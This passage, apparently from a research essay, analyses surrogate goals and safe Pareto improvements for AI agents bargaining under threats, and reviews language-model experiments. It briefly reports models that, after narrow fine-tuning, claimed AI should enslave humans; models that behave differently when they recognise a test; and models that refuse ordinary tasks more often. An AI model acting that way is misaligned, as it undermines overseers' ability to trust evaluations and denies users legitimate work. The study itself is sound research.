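| 68% | −68 | 36 | 42.4 |
| 100% | −100 | 100 | 100 |

If the rival has to burn only 80, the rival can tolerate a shortfall of about 4.4 percentage points. If the ads would do 300 in harm, the owner gains however often the agent gives in. If the ads would do only 20 in harm, the owner can tolerate an excess of at most 8 points.

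An agent that simply compared 20 with 100 would never give in, so the last case requires a delegate that misjudges threats. Such delegates are plausible, since Oesterheld and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that even strong language models often gave in to pointless threats.

### The price of compensating the threatener

The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda proposes this kind of discount for cases where a threatener can't be sure that the target will treat the two threats alike. It describes the ratio of the two execution costs as compensating the threatener for the risk of making a surrogate threat. In the example, that ratio is 100/80, or 1.25. With a much smaller discount, where the rival had to burn 99 instead of 100, it could tolerate a shortfall of only 0.2 points.

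The discount can hurt the owner even if the agent makes no errors. With equal concession rates, the rival expects 28 from the surrogate threat instead of 20. If this higher payoff leads rivals to make more threats, the owner may end up worse off even though each threat does less harm.

The owner may also not know how large a discount is needed, because threateners may have private information about what each threat would cost them, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. Suppose rivals' costs for the ads are spread evenly between 60 and 100 and known only to them. If the agent is equally likely to give in to either threat, a rival prefers the cheaper one. A surrogate threat that costs 80 then attracts only half of the rivals. One that costs 60 attracts nearly all of them, but it also makes each threat worth 8 more to them on average. Baumann says the target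 therefore has to trade a better chance of deflecting threats against a weaker bargaining position.

Owners could instead make the default threat less attractive. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent could give in to default threats less often, but warn that this could backfire if a threatener ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence. Suppose the ads would do 300 in harm and the agent gives in to the threat of ads 55% of the time instead of 60%. If the owner still faces that threat, both sides are worse off, because the owner expects −190 instead of −180 and the rival expects 10 instead of 20. The change may still be reasonable for the owner, who gains 120 from every threat that the surrogate goal deflects and so comes out ahead on average if more than one threat in thirteen is deflected. But a discount on the surrogate threat avoids the added loss when deflection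 fails.

### Errors that don't average out

If the agent sometimes gives in too often and sometimes too rarely, the errors cancel as long as it gives in at the right rate on average and the stakes are the same, but they may not cancel if the stakes differ. Suppose the agent gives in 5 percentage points too rarely when the demand and the execution cost are both 1,000, and 5 percentage points too often when both are 100. The threatener then loses 100 on average in the first situation and gains 10 on average in the second.

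Oesterheld and colleagues use the squared difference, which treats an excess and a shortfall alike. But the two harm different parties, so a principal would also want to know the direction of the error and how much is at stake when it occurs.

The choice of surrogate goal can itself cause a shortfall. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* considers a target whose relatives also want her to stay alive. A death threat puts pressure on the whole family, but if the relatives have adopted different surrogate goals, a threat to make a platinum sphere puts pressure only on her. If the relatives would have helped to pay, the threatener may get less from the surrogate threat even if the target responds to both threats in the same way.

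### Leakage into other situations

A new goal may also change what the delegate does when nobody has made a surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues worry, for example, that an agent averse to burning money might campaign against art installations in which people burn banknotes. It might also stop paying attention to what a threat is about, and give in when somebody threatens to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

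The expected-loss bound leaves out such costs because it compares only two ways of playing the same game. An agent could respond to every surrogate threat exactly as it would have to the default threat, so that ε is zero, and still waste its owner's money the rest of the time. The game's payoffs don't limit these losses either. The owner loses at most 100 by giving in to the rival, but an agent with access to the company's accounts could spend far more on preventing fires.

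The frequency of threats therefore matters. In the example with 300 in harm and equal concession rates, the surrogate goal saves the owner 120 per threat. If only one decision in 1,000 involves such a threat, the benefit averages 0.12 per decision. An average loss of about 0.12 per decision in the other 999 would cancel it.

Some of this waste may be deliberate. Baumann observes that people infer an agent's goals partly from its behaviour. A rival who never sees the agent try to stop money from burning may doubt that it cares, and threaten to run the ads after all. The agent could spend money on its surrogate goal to make it credible, but the owner wanted to avoid that interference. If a threat came once every 100 days, this spending would be worth at most 1.20 a day to the owner, and that much only if the surrogate goal were certain to fail without it and certain to work with it. Baumann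 hopes that future AI systems will have transparent goals, so that they can prove what they care about without acting on it.

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests two ways to limit leakage. The target could pick something that almost never occurs naturally, such as a platinum sphere of an exact size. Or the goal could stay inactive until somebody makes a threat, but the agent would then need to recognise threats, which the post warns are hard to tell apart from offers of mutually beneficial trade.

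An agent that sees threats where there are none lets the surrogate goal leak, while one that overlooks real threats gives in too rarely. For example, an agent that misses 5% of surrogate threats and ignores those it misses will give in 57% of the time instead of 60%. When a surrogate threat costs 80, the rival loses out only if the agent misses more than 7.4%. Making the detector stricter to prevent leakage can make it miss more real threats, so the owner may then need to offer a larger discount.

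Surrogate goals can also spread losses to other agents. If several agents share a surrogate goal, a threat against it puts pressure on all of them, including those the default threat would not have affected. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* notes that agents whose original goals overlap only partly may avoid sharing a surrogate goal for this reason.

For AI systems, training may cause leakage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises two experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Some models behaved this way in as many as 50% of cases. In the other experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes in music and architecture,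 and 15.9% of its answers to similar test questions were then misaligned. A surrogate goal such as an intense dread of burning money is also an odd but harmless preference, but neither experiment involved surrogate goals, so they establish only that such side effects are possible.

In the Demand Game, the parliaments can limit leakage by paying Alice and Bob according to the new payoffs for this dispute only. Leakage has no such natural limit when an AI agent carries its surrogate goal into every later task.

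### Is an imperfect improvement good enough?

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* argues for accepting some error, because preventing threats from harming what the target originally valued "would already go a long way". If an executed threat could kill people, an error of a few percentage points in how often an agent gives in seems minor compared with the benefit of removing that possibility.

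A party that may lose has no obvious reason to cooperate. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that many people's sense of fairness and instinct to retaliate seem to commit them to resisting "commitment trickery" that clearly leaves them worse off. They also expect that going along with a one-sided SPI would usually help a player's reputation, whereas giving in to coercion would not. But this distinction depends on the SPI being safe. If an agent gives in to surrogate threats 2 percentage points less often than it should, the threatener can't easily tell whether this is an error or a deliberate attempt to gain an advantage.

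When the harm is large, the owner usually gains enough to compensate the rival, which removes this objection. With equal execution costs and a shortfall of 2 points, the rival loses 4 per threate while the owner gains 122. Lowering the cost of the surrogate threat from 100 to 90 would be enough to make up the rival's loss. The owner needs only a rough upper limit on the error to choose the discount.

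One-sided surrogate goals also don't require the other side's consent. If the agent responds to default threats as it always did, a rival who knows that the agent gives in less often to the surrogate threat can threaten to run the ads instead, which leaves both sides where they started. The rival loses only if it makes the surrogate threat without knowing this. The case for accepting an imperfect improvement is strong here, provided that leakage is small and threats don't become more frequent.

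Mutual disarmament is harder to justify this way, because either parliament can refuse, and a parliament certain of victory has no gain to offset the harm from an error. If the countries disagree about which game they are playing, the harm to its country could also be as great as that of the war the agreement was meant to avoid. An outsider may rightly think both countries should sign anyway, but the agreement can't prevent a war unless both parliaments think so too.

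## Can the other side's response turn a small error into a large loss?

In the calculations for surrogate goals so far, the rival makes its threat no matter how likely it is to succeed. A real rival would make a threat only if it expected to profit, so a slight change in how often the owner's AI agent gives in can determine whether the rival makes the threat.

### The point at which a threat pays

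In the threat model from the last section, the rival gains d if the agent gives in and loses c by carrying out its threat if the agent refuses. Threatening therefore benefits the rival on average if the agent gives in more than c/(c + d) of the time, or more than half the time if c and d are both 100.

Suppose the agent gives in to the threat of negative ads 49% of the time. The rival would lose 2 on average by making that threat, so it leaves the owner alone, and the owner loses nothing. The owner then adds a surrogate goal, but because of a quirk of wording, the agent gives in to the threat to burn money 51% of the time. The rival now gains 2 on average by making that threat, so it does, and the owner loses 51 on average.

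If the rival had made a threat in either case, the owner would have lost only 2 from an error of 2 percentage points. The loss is now 25 times as large, and a smaller error barely reduces it. If the agent goes from 49.9% to 50.1%, its owner loses 50.1, because the rival switches to making the threat at a point where the choice matters little to the rival but a great deal to the owner.

The expected-loss bound still holds, but only if the mismatch probability covers the rival's choices as well as the agent's. The default outcome was "no threat" and the new outcome always involves a threat, so the mismatch probability is 100%. A tester who looked only at the agent would report a difference of 2 points.

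The jump matters less to an owner who faces many different situations. Suppose the agent's concession rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, and the agent always gives in to surrogate threats 2 percentage points too often. New threats then appear in 2% of situations, and the owner loses about 51 in each, or about 1 per situation on average. The owner loses about 1 more because the agent also gives in too often to rivals who would have made a threat anyway. If the ads would do 300 in harm, the surrogate goal saves 37.5 per situation, far more than the two losses combined.

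Some owners have a reason to stay near the threshold, though. If the ads would do more harm than leaving the market, an owner wants the agent to give in to the occasional rival who threatens without calculating, but also wants to deter the rivals who do calculate. The best concession rate is then just below 50%, where a small error does the most damage.

A rival who knows the agent's errors can also choose which of them to exploit. Suppose the agent gives in to the threat of ads 60% of the time, and to the threat of burning money 65% of the time in half of all situations and 55% in the rest. The errors average zero, but the rival threatens to burn money only where the agent gives in 65% of the time and threatens to run ads everywhere else, so it expects 25 on average instead of 20. If the ads do 300 in harm, the surrogate goal saves the owner 57.5 per threat, less than half of the 120 it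 would save if the agent made no errors and the rival always threatened to burn money.

### A discount can invite threats

Making the surrogate threat cheaper protects the rival against an agent that gives in too rarely, but it also lowers the rate of giving in above which threatening is profitable. Suppose burning money costs the rival only 80 and the agent gives in to either threat exactly 49% of the time. On average, the surrogate threat then earns the rival 8.2 and the owner loses 49, even though the agent has made no error and nobody would have threatened the owner by default.

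| Cost of burning money | Shortfall the rival can tolerate if the agent gives in to ads 60% of the time | Concession rate above which the surrogate threat pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 99 | 0.2 points | 49.7% |
| 90 | 2.1 points | 47.4% |
| 80 | 4.4 points | 44.4% |

With 300 in harm, each deflected threat saves the owner 120 and each new one loses the owner less than 50, so the owner comes out ahead even with two new threats for every one deflected. If the ads would do only 20 in harm, a deflected threat saves 8, and one new threat for every six deflected uses up the benefit.

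The owner could offer the discount only to rivals who would have threatened to run the ads anyway. But then the owner would need to know what the ads would cost each rival, and rivals have no reason to reveal that.

### Threatener-neutrality

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls a change of goals threatener-friendly if it makes threats more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. The post recommends staying as close to neutral as possible, since a friendly change invites extortion and a hostile one may provoke punishment. The threatener would aim that punishment at what the target originally valued, because the target cares only about that while deciding whether to adopt the new goal.

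The post doesn't present this as a conclusive argument against hostile measures, such as a firm commitment never to give in. But it suggests adopting the surrogate goal before taking such measures, so that any punishment for them falls on something harmless.

Exact neutrality would prevent the jump in the first example, since an agent that gives in to one threat 49% of the time would do the same for an equally costly one. But as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, a threatener who is indifferent between the two threats may still choose the harmful one. Baumann notes that if everyone knew everything relevant, an infinitesimal concession would be enough to make the threatener prefer the other threat. Making the money-burning threat cost 99.9 instead of 100 would lower the threshold only to 49.97%.

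In practice, how attractive each threat is varies between threateners and over time. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* therefore suggests that the target could adopt a rule that assigns a suitable surrogate goal to each set of circumstances.

### What the threatener knows

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who knows more than the target about what the threatener would lose or gain by carrying out each threat. The target first decides whether to hand over an amount R. If it refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out a threat that would make the target lose T, which is more than R. If both sides knew that carrying out the threat would also hurt the threatener, the target would refuse. But the threatener may benefit from following through, for example by building a reputation, and only the threatener knows whether it would. The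 target gives in if R is less than T times the probability that the threatener would follow through. With R = 100 and T = 300, the target gives in if that probability is more than one in three.

Let θ_O and θ_S be the threatener's payoffs from carrying out the original and the surrogate threat. Baumann assumes that the surrogate goal is perfectly credible, so the threatener threatens it instead whenever θ_S is higher than θ_O. If the threatener follows through with probability p, the surrogate goal reduces the target's expected loss by p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O).

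The target also has to pay more, because a threatener can bargain harder when its threat costs less to carry out. Baumann estimates the increase with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two sides' gains from reaching an agreement. It sets the payment at α(T − C)/2, where C is the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat and α, between 0 and 1, measures the threat's credibility. The average payment therefore rises by α/2 times the expected value of θ_S − θ_O, counting negative differences as zero.

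In Baumann's example, both payoffs are normally distributed with variance 1. θ_O has mean 0 and θ_S has mean μ, so a higher μ makes the surrogate goal more favorable to threateners. The values below follow from Baumann's formulas.

| μ | Share of threats deflected | Average rise in the payment |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24% | 0.10α |
| 0 | 50% | 0.28α |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60α |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03α |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50α |

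At μ = 0, the surrogate goal is neutral on average, but half of the threats still hit the original goal and the target pays more. Threateners threaten the surrogate goal only when it suits them, just as the rival exploited only the errors in its favour. Deflecting nearly all threats is expensive, because raising μ from 2 to 3 increases the payment by about as much as raising it from 1 to 2 but deflects only another 6% of threats, compared with 16%.

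Baumann concludes that for some values of T, p and α, there may be no degree of friendliness that makes the surrogate goal worthwhile. This isn't quite true in the normal example. If μ is low enough, the few threateners who choose the surrogate goal gain so little from the switch that the payment hardly rises, and the target still gains slightly, though the benefit may be negligible. Baumann also thinks the gain can outweigh the loss if T is large.

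The example treats the two payoffs as independent, which makes the trade-off look worse than it has to be. If their correlation is 0.75, deflecting any given share of threats raises the payment by half as much, and if it is 0.99, by a tenth as much. This is a good reason to choose a surrogate threat that resembles the default one, such as burning the $100 that the rival would have spent on ads. Even then, the model may understate the target's loss, because it includes higher payments but not threats that nobody would have made by default.

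The threatener may also be unsure how much the target cares about the surrogate goal. Baumann (2019) shows in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* that this uncertainty can require a much larger concession if threateners lose a lot from picking an invulnerable target and gain little from picking an exceptionally vulnerable one. In one example, a target with vulnerability x is worth 1 − 1/x to the threatener, whose estimates of vulnerability are log-normal (their logarithms are normally distributed). Suppose the threatener knows exactly how vulnerable the original goal is, and the logarithm of its estimate for the surrogate goal has a standard deviation of σ. The surrogate goal then has to look more vulnerable on average by a factor of at least e^(σ²), which is about 1.04 if σ is 0.2 and 2.7 if σ is 1.

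Baumann doubts that a target can do much about σ and leaves open whether real threateners have such payoffs. The rival in the business example does not, because its payoff rises linearly with the agent's concession rate. If it maximises its expected payoff, it needs no extra compensation for uncertainty about that rate.

### Do demands rise only slightly?

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which calls a surrogate goal an approximate SPI, DiGiovanni expects a small discount to do little damage. The discount might raise the threatener's demands very slightly, in proportion to the difference in cost between the two threats. This seems at odds with the jump from 0 to 51, but both can be right, depending on whether the rival can adjust the size of its demand.

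Suppose the rival can demand any amount d up to 200, and the agent gives in with probability 1 − d/200. If carrying out the threat costs the rival 100, the rival's best demand is 50. The agent gives in 75% of the time, so the owner pays 37.5 on average. If burning money instead costs the rival only 99, the best demand rises to 50.5 and the average payment to 37.7. The payment rises only slightly because the rival would have made a threat in both cases.

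Suppose the rival also has to spend 13 on preparing any threat. The best default threat earns 12.5 before that expense, so the rival doesn't make one. If burning money costs 98, the best surrogate threat earns just over 13 before the expense, so the rival makes it, and the owner pays 38 on average instead of nothing. DiGiovanni's remark therefore applies to threats that would have occurred anyway, but a slight discount can still create new ones if threats have a fixed cost or the demand is all-or-nothing.

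### When the improvement itself changes the bargaining

The parties may also deviate on purpose because an SPI is available. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and cites an objection by Vojta Kovařík. In Kovařík's 2021 example, bandits ambush a caravan carrying goods worth 10. The table gives the caravan's payoff first.

| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
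|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Each side spends 1 on food. If the caravan gives in to armed bandits, goods worth 2 get trampled and the two sides split the rest. If it resists them, both sides suffer injuries and all the goods are lost. Unarmed bandits do no damage, so each side ends up with 4 if the caravan gives in, and the caravan keeps all its goods if it resists. The bandits could also leave the caravan alone and forage, leaving them with 0 and the caravan with 9. Kovařík assumes that, by default, the bandits come armed and the caravan gives in.

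In the SPI, the bandits leave their weapons at home and the caravan treats them as if they were armed. Both sides do better than if the bandits had been armed, whether the caravan gives in or resists. But a merchant makes that choice for the caravan in advance. The bandits do better unarmed whatever the merchant chooses. The merchant can therefore count on their coming unarmed, and gets 9 instead of 4 by ordering the caravan to resist. This is the only equilibrium if the bandits always make a demand. They get −1, although they would have had 3 if nobody had thought of the SPI. If they can still forage, they get 0.

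The caravan resists armed and unarmed bandits alike, so it satisfies the isomorphism assumption perfectly, and a tester who compared the two responses would find no error. But the caravan's response to armed bandits has changed, and that response was supposed to be the fixed baseline for the comparison.

This can happen without anyone planning it if there are many merchants and bandits and the more profitable strategies spread. Unarmed demands spread first. Once more than half of the bandits come unarmed, caravans that resist do better than those that give in, so resistance spreads too. Suppose 40% of bandits still come armed when all the merchants have switched to resisting. Until the bandits adapt, 40% of ambushes end in the violence that the SPI was meant to prevent and that never happened by default.

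In a variant of the example, the bandits can take up farming for a payoff of 1, and they do so once banditry stops being profitable. Their leaving is a larger loss if they are rangers who keep the route free of monsters in return for a share of the goods. If the merchant refuses to pay, the rangers leave to farm. The caravan would then get −1 by travelling, so it stays at home for 0. The two sides end up with 0 and 1 instead of 3 and 3, so the mere availability of the SPI has hurt both.

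The bandits can protect themselves by visibly committing to come armed. The caravan then gives in as before, and the SPI achieves nothing.

A delegate might harden its position without any new instructions. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that a language model may be less inclined to give in to a threat it knows is a surrogate, because it also knows that the user won't really be harmed.

### Can the parties promise not to bargain harder?

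Oesterheld has replied that the difficulty is real but often avoidable. In a comment that DiGiovanni quotes, he gives the example of someone who will hand their resources to an AI system in 20 years. The problem would arise if expecting to use a surrogate goal changed many of that person's decisions in the meantime, such as how to train the system. But it doesn't arise for an agent that changes its own goals immediately, because the new goals then guide all its later decisions. It also needn't arise if the SPI covers a single isolated dispute.

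For example, two parties could send lawyers to negotiate and agree to pay them only according to the payoffs of the transformed game. A client might beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would have a financial reason to ignore the request. Oesterheld concedes that the client could hire a more aggressive lawyer, though he doubts that clients could easily tell how aggressive different lawyers are. Kovařík suspects that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise, but he agrees that the pressure to hire them may be weak in one-off disputes.

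Another reply is that the merchant should promise to give the orders that would have been best if bandits could only come armed, and that the bandits should disarm only in return for that promise. Promising only to treat armed and unarmed bandits alike isn't enough, since a caravan that always resists already does so. Kovařík accepts that the stronger promise would work but doesn't see how a person could commit to it. A world without SPIs might differ in so many ways that nobody could say what the merchant would have ordered. Programs that determine the default outcome before improving on it, like those in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, can settle part of this comparison in advance.

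The promise doesn't have to be perfect. If the caravan gives in to unarmed bandits with probability g, the bandits expect 5g − 1, which is no less than their default payoff of 3 when g is at least 80%. They can therefore tolerate a merchant who becomes somewhat tougher. But the merchant gains by becoming tougher still, so the deviation is unlikely to stay within this limit by itself.

### Two kinds of independence

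DiGiovanni proposes two conditions that a party might impose before it joins an SPI, and describes both as provisional.

- **Participation independence:** the other side makes the same demands as it would have made if this party had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the other side makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before choosing them, that this party would not take part.

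An agent that demands 60% of a disputed resource from everyone satisfies the first condition, but it violates the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would refuse the SPI. The caravan that always resists also satisfies only the first condition. It resists whether or not the bandits disarm, but the merchant would have told it to give in if the merchant had known the bandits would come armed.

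Participation independence gives the bandits a reason to join. If the caravan resists whether or not they join, they get −1 unarmed and −2 armed. DiGiovanni reports that each side prefers to take part if all sides commit at the same time, this condition holds, and some assumptions about beliefs are met. But this result compares joining with staying out when the merchant already expects SPIs, so it doesn't guarantee the bandits the 3 they would have had without SPIs.

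Foreknowledge independence comes closer to that guarantee. DiGiovanni says that the argument for requiring it is less clear, although some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that an agent that satisfies it does no extra damage when it meets someone who won't use the SPI. The always-resisting caravan does cause extra damage in this case, because each side gets −2 instead of 3 when the caravan meets armed bandits.

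The assumptions about beliefs may fail too. A party has to expect that those who stay out of the SPI won't bargain harder against those who join. DiGiovanni defends this expectation on the grounds that a party could limit its offer of a better fallback to opponents who don't bargain harder. But opponents may notice only that a party uses SPIs, not the details of its offer. They may then raise their demands because they think conflict with it would do little harm.

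It could help if an agent adopts a surrogate goal before it decides what to demand, because it then cares about the surrogate threats it may provoke and has no reason to become reckless. If it decides first, it can set its demands knowing that the coming threats will be harmless. The merchant can do the same, because it gives its orders while expecting the bandits to be unarmed.

### Disagreement about who gains from the errors

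Players who disagree about the default game can still agree on an exact SPI. When the correspondence is only approximate, they need beliefs about the errors, and those beliefs may differ.

Suppose both parliaments in the Demand Game expect war with a probability of 1% and mismatches 5% of the time. Aliceland believes that every mismatch will take the desert from Alice and give it to Bob, while Bobbesia believes the opposite. Each expects to gain 0.06 from avoiding war and lose 0.10 from mismatches, so both refuse to sign, even though both believe the agreement would raise their combined payoff by 0.12.

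If Aliceland and Bobbesia agreed that the errors favoured Bob, Aliceland would expect to lose 0.04 and Bobbesia to gain 0.16. Bobbesia could then pay Aliceland 0.05, and both would be better off. When they disagree, each wants compensation from the other. Each also has a reason to exaggerate how much the errors will hurt it.

Insurance against mismatches wouldn't solve this either, because the default outcome usually stays unknown, so nobody could tell when the policy should pay out. But the parliaments needn't agree on the direction of the errors if they can agree that mismatches occur at most 3% of the time, which is the limit for a 1% chance of war.

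An owner and a rival can reach a similar deadlock over a surrogate goal. Suppose both know that the agent gives in to the threat of ads 60% of the time. The rival thinks it gives in to the threat of burning money 57% of the time, and the owner thinks 63%. The rival won't switch threats unless burning money costs it at most 86. At that cost, the owner estimates that the surrogate threat would be worth 31 to rivals instead of 20, which might attract more of them. If the ads would do 20 in harm, the owner expects to save only 5 per threat and may reasonably refuse to lower the cost that far. If they would do 300 in harm, the owner expects to save 117 and can accept a cost based on the rival's estimate.

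## How far do language-model agents deviate?

The owner and the rival disagreed by 6 percentage points about how often the agent gives in to surrogate threats, and they could in principle settle this by testing the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues appear to have published the only such test. Some of their methods for giving a language model a surrogate goal came close to preserving its concession rates on average, but the models are old and the measure leaves out much of what a rival would want to know.

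### The test

GPT-4 drafted the 101 scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its online directory. In the default version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener would waste the money on something nobody cares about.

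In the experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues, a model decides whether the target of a threat should give in. Some models never gave in to any threat, and a surrogate goal for such a model is trivially accurate because the model never gives in to surrogate threats either. Others gave in to nearly every threat. To get a default behaviour worth copying, the researchers told the models to ignore threats that wouldn't harm the user and always to give in to highly effective ones. The default is therefore the behaviour of a carefully instructed model, which may differ from that of the same model with an ordinary prompt.

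The simplest of the four methods compared adds a long instruction to the prompt. It tells the model to treat a threat to burn $1,000 exactly like a threat to spend $1,000 on harming the user, and to disregard the surrogate goal in all other situations.

The second method is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples. In the simplest variant, the researchers paired surrogate threats with GPT-3.5's own responses to the corresponding default threats, so that it would learn to respond to both in the same way. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. In other variants, GPT-4 wrote the responses, and the researchers discarded some so that the proportion giving in to the threat roughly matched the default. Training on GPT-3.5's own responses worked better than training on GPT-4's.

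The third method splits the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first checks whether somebody is threatening to burn their own money. If so, it rewrites the text so that the threatener would spend the same amount on an ordinary threat. It then responds to the rewritten text using the default prompt, without seeing the original. The fourth method is the same, except that a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 71 scenarios does the rewriting.

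### What worked

| Method | Match between surrogate and default threats | Pointless threats | Typical change in decisions without threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | Inconsistent across models | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | Good | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | Good on all models | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

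The simple prompt also changed models' responses to default threats, though these responses should have stayed the same. A rival that ignores the surrogate goal and threatens to run ads anyway therefore faces an opponent that behaves differently than it would have without the surrogate goal. Fine-tuning and the three-step method left those responses almost unchanged.

The last column comes from 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. In 266 of them somebody plans to burn it, and in the other 950 the danger is accidental. A change of 1 to 5 points probably overstates the leakage in everyday use, because most decisions don't involve burning money. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on these tests, mostly because the model refused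 to answer more often, but it didn't harm GPT-4's performance.

Refusals were a problem for the three-step method too. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios were usable. An agent's owner can't leave out the other 46 as an experimenter can. If the agent gives in to 60% of default threats, and refusing to answer has the same effect as refusing to give in, it would give in to only about 33% of surrogate threats. That 27-point shortfall is far larger than the rival could tolerate with the discounts considered earlier.

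All three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2023 or early 2024 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones. Newer models might follow the simple prompt more accurately, or might be better at noticing that nobody is really in danger. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on current models. In related work, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes initial tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, and a planned benchmark of how well models understand SPIs, though very limited staff capacity is holding the work back. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, a guide to the tests by DiGiovanni (2026), likewise concerns behaviour and reasoning that would interfere with SPIs, so a model could pass such tests and still respond differently to the two kinds of threat.

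### What the squared error leaves out

The squared error compares two probabilities of giving in, but Oesterheld and colleagues estimate them from only 20 responses to each threat. Even if a model had a 50% chance of giving in to either threat, the squared difference between the two observed frequencies would average 0.025, about the same as the square of a 16-point gap. The researchers therefore subtract an estimate of this sampling noise. The corrected score is right on average, but it can be negative when the true difference is close to zero, as several of their scores are.

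The correction removes the bias but not the uncertainty. If a method worked perfectly and the model gave in half the time in every scenario, a rough calculation suggests that the corrected score for 101 scenarios would usually fall between −0.007 and 0.007. A score near zero is therefore compatible with a typical error of about 8 points. If the model instead gave in 90% of the time, the range would be narrower, and a typical error of about 5 points could go unnoticed.

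Even an exact score would not show how the error is spread across scenarios. The researchers point out that a squared error of 0.001 corresponds to an average difference of about 3 points. The model could be off by 3.2 points in every scenario, in either direction, or off by 32 points in one scenario and exactly right in the other 100.

In the example of the business owner and the rival, with 100 at stake and an execution cost of 100, the rival loses 2 for each percentage point by which the agent gives in too rarely. The table shows how a score of 0.001 could affect the rival if all 101 scenarios had these stakes.

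| Pattern of errors | Rival's average change per threat | Rival's worst change in any scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 points too rarely everywhere | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| 3.2 points too often everywhere | +6.3 | +6.3 |
| 3.2 points too rarely in half, too often in half | About 0 | −6.3 |
| 32 points too rarely in one scenario, exact elsewhere | −0.6 | −64 |

The middle column matters to a rival who can't tell the scenarios apart. A rival who knows the agent well would avoid making surrogate threats in scenarios where the agent gives in too rarely. Reporting the average signed error next to the squared error would be easy, since both come from the same responses.

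### How large would a test have to be?

With 20 responses to each threat and a concession rate near 60%, the standard error of the difference between the two concession rates is about 15 points, so a gap in a single scenario would have to be about 30 points to stand out clearly from chance.

The rival's tolerance is much smaller. If burning money costs it 80 instead of 100, it can accept a shortfall of 4.4 points. The usual formula for the number of responses needed for each threat is

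n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2q(1 − q) / gap²,

where q is the concession rate. The two numbers in the first bracket correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a gap of 4.4 points near q = 0.6, n is about 1,950. Smaller discounts require far larger tests, because halving the gap quadruples n. At a cost of 90 the tolerance is 2.1 points and n is about 8,500. At a cost of 99 it is 0.2 points and n is more than 900,000.

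Failing to detect a gap also doesn't show that there is none. A rival would want the tester to show, with 95% confidence, that the shortfall is below 4.4 points. If the two rates were equal, the tester would need about 1,500 responses to each threat to have an 80% chance of establishing that bound.

Collecting this many responses is feasible for one scenario or for an average. With 20 responses per scenario, the 101 scenarios give 2,020 responses to each kind of threat, enough to estimate the average signed error in these scenarios to within about 3 points. But testing every scenario separately for a gap of 4.4 points would take almost 400,000 responses, and about five scenarios would seem to show a gap by chance even if the model were perfect.

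A tester can sometimes avoid sampling. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, read the probability of each action directly from the output of a model whose internals are public. These probabilities are exact if the model chooses an action without first writing out its reasoning. If it does reason first, its choice depends on what it writes, so the tester has to sample the reasoning.

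### Staged threats and real ones

Test responses show only how the agent behaves in the test scenarios, however many a tester collects. These scenarios are short, make the demand explicit and often put a dollar figure on the cost of the threat. A real rival might only hint at a threat, or argue with the agent about whether burning money matters. Oesterheld and colleagues prepared versions in which the threatener is aggressive, calm or subtle, or argues that the target should care about the money, but they didn't use them in their reported results.

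A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes work at Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that test results could then fail to predict behaviour in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of test awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in ordinary use.

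It's less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites mixed results. In a 2025 study, Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal sense of being tested and found that safety-related behaviour shifted, though the size and direction of the shift varied by model. Knecht and colleagues added remarks about being tested to models' written reasoning or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers.

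For a surrogate goal, suspecting a test matters only if it affects the agent's responses to the two threats differently. If it lowers the chance of giving in to each threat by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same. But hardly anyone threatens to burn their own money, so a surrogate threat may look more like a test than a default threat does. Suppose the agent suspects a test in 30% of surrogate threats and 10% of default threats, and is 20 points less likely to give in when it does. It will then give in to surrogate threats 4 points less often than to default threats. If the suspicion arises only in staged scenarios, the tester will report a shortfall that wouldn't exist in real use. If real surrogate threats look just as odd to the agent, the shortfall will also occur in real use, and the rival will be worse off.

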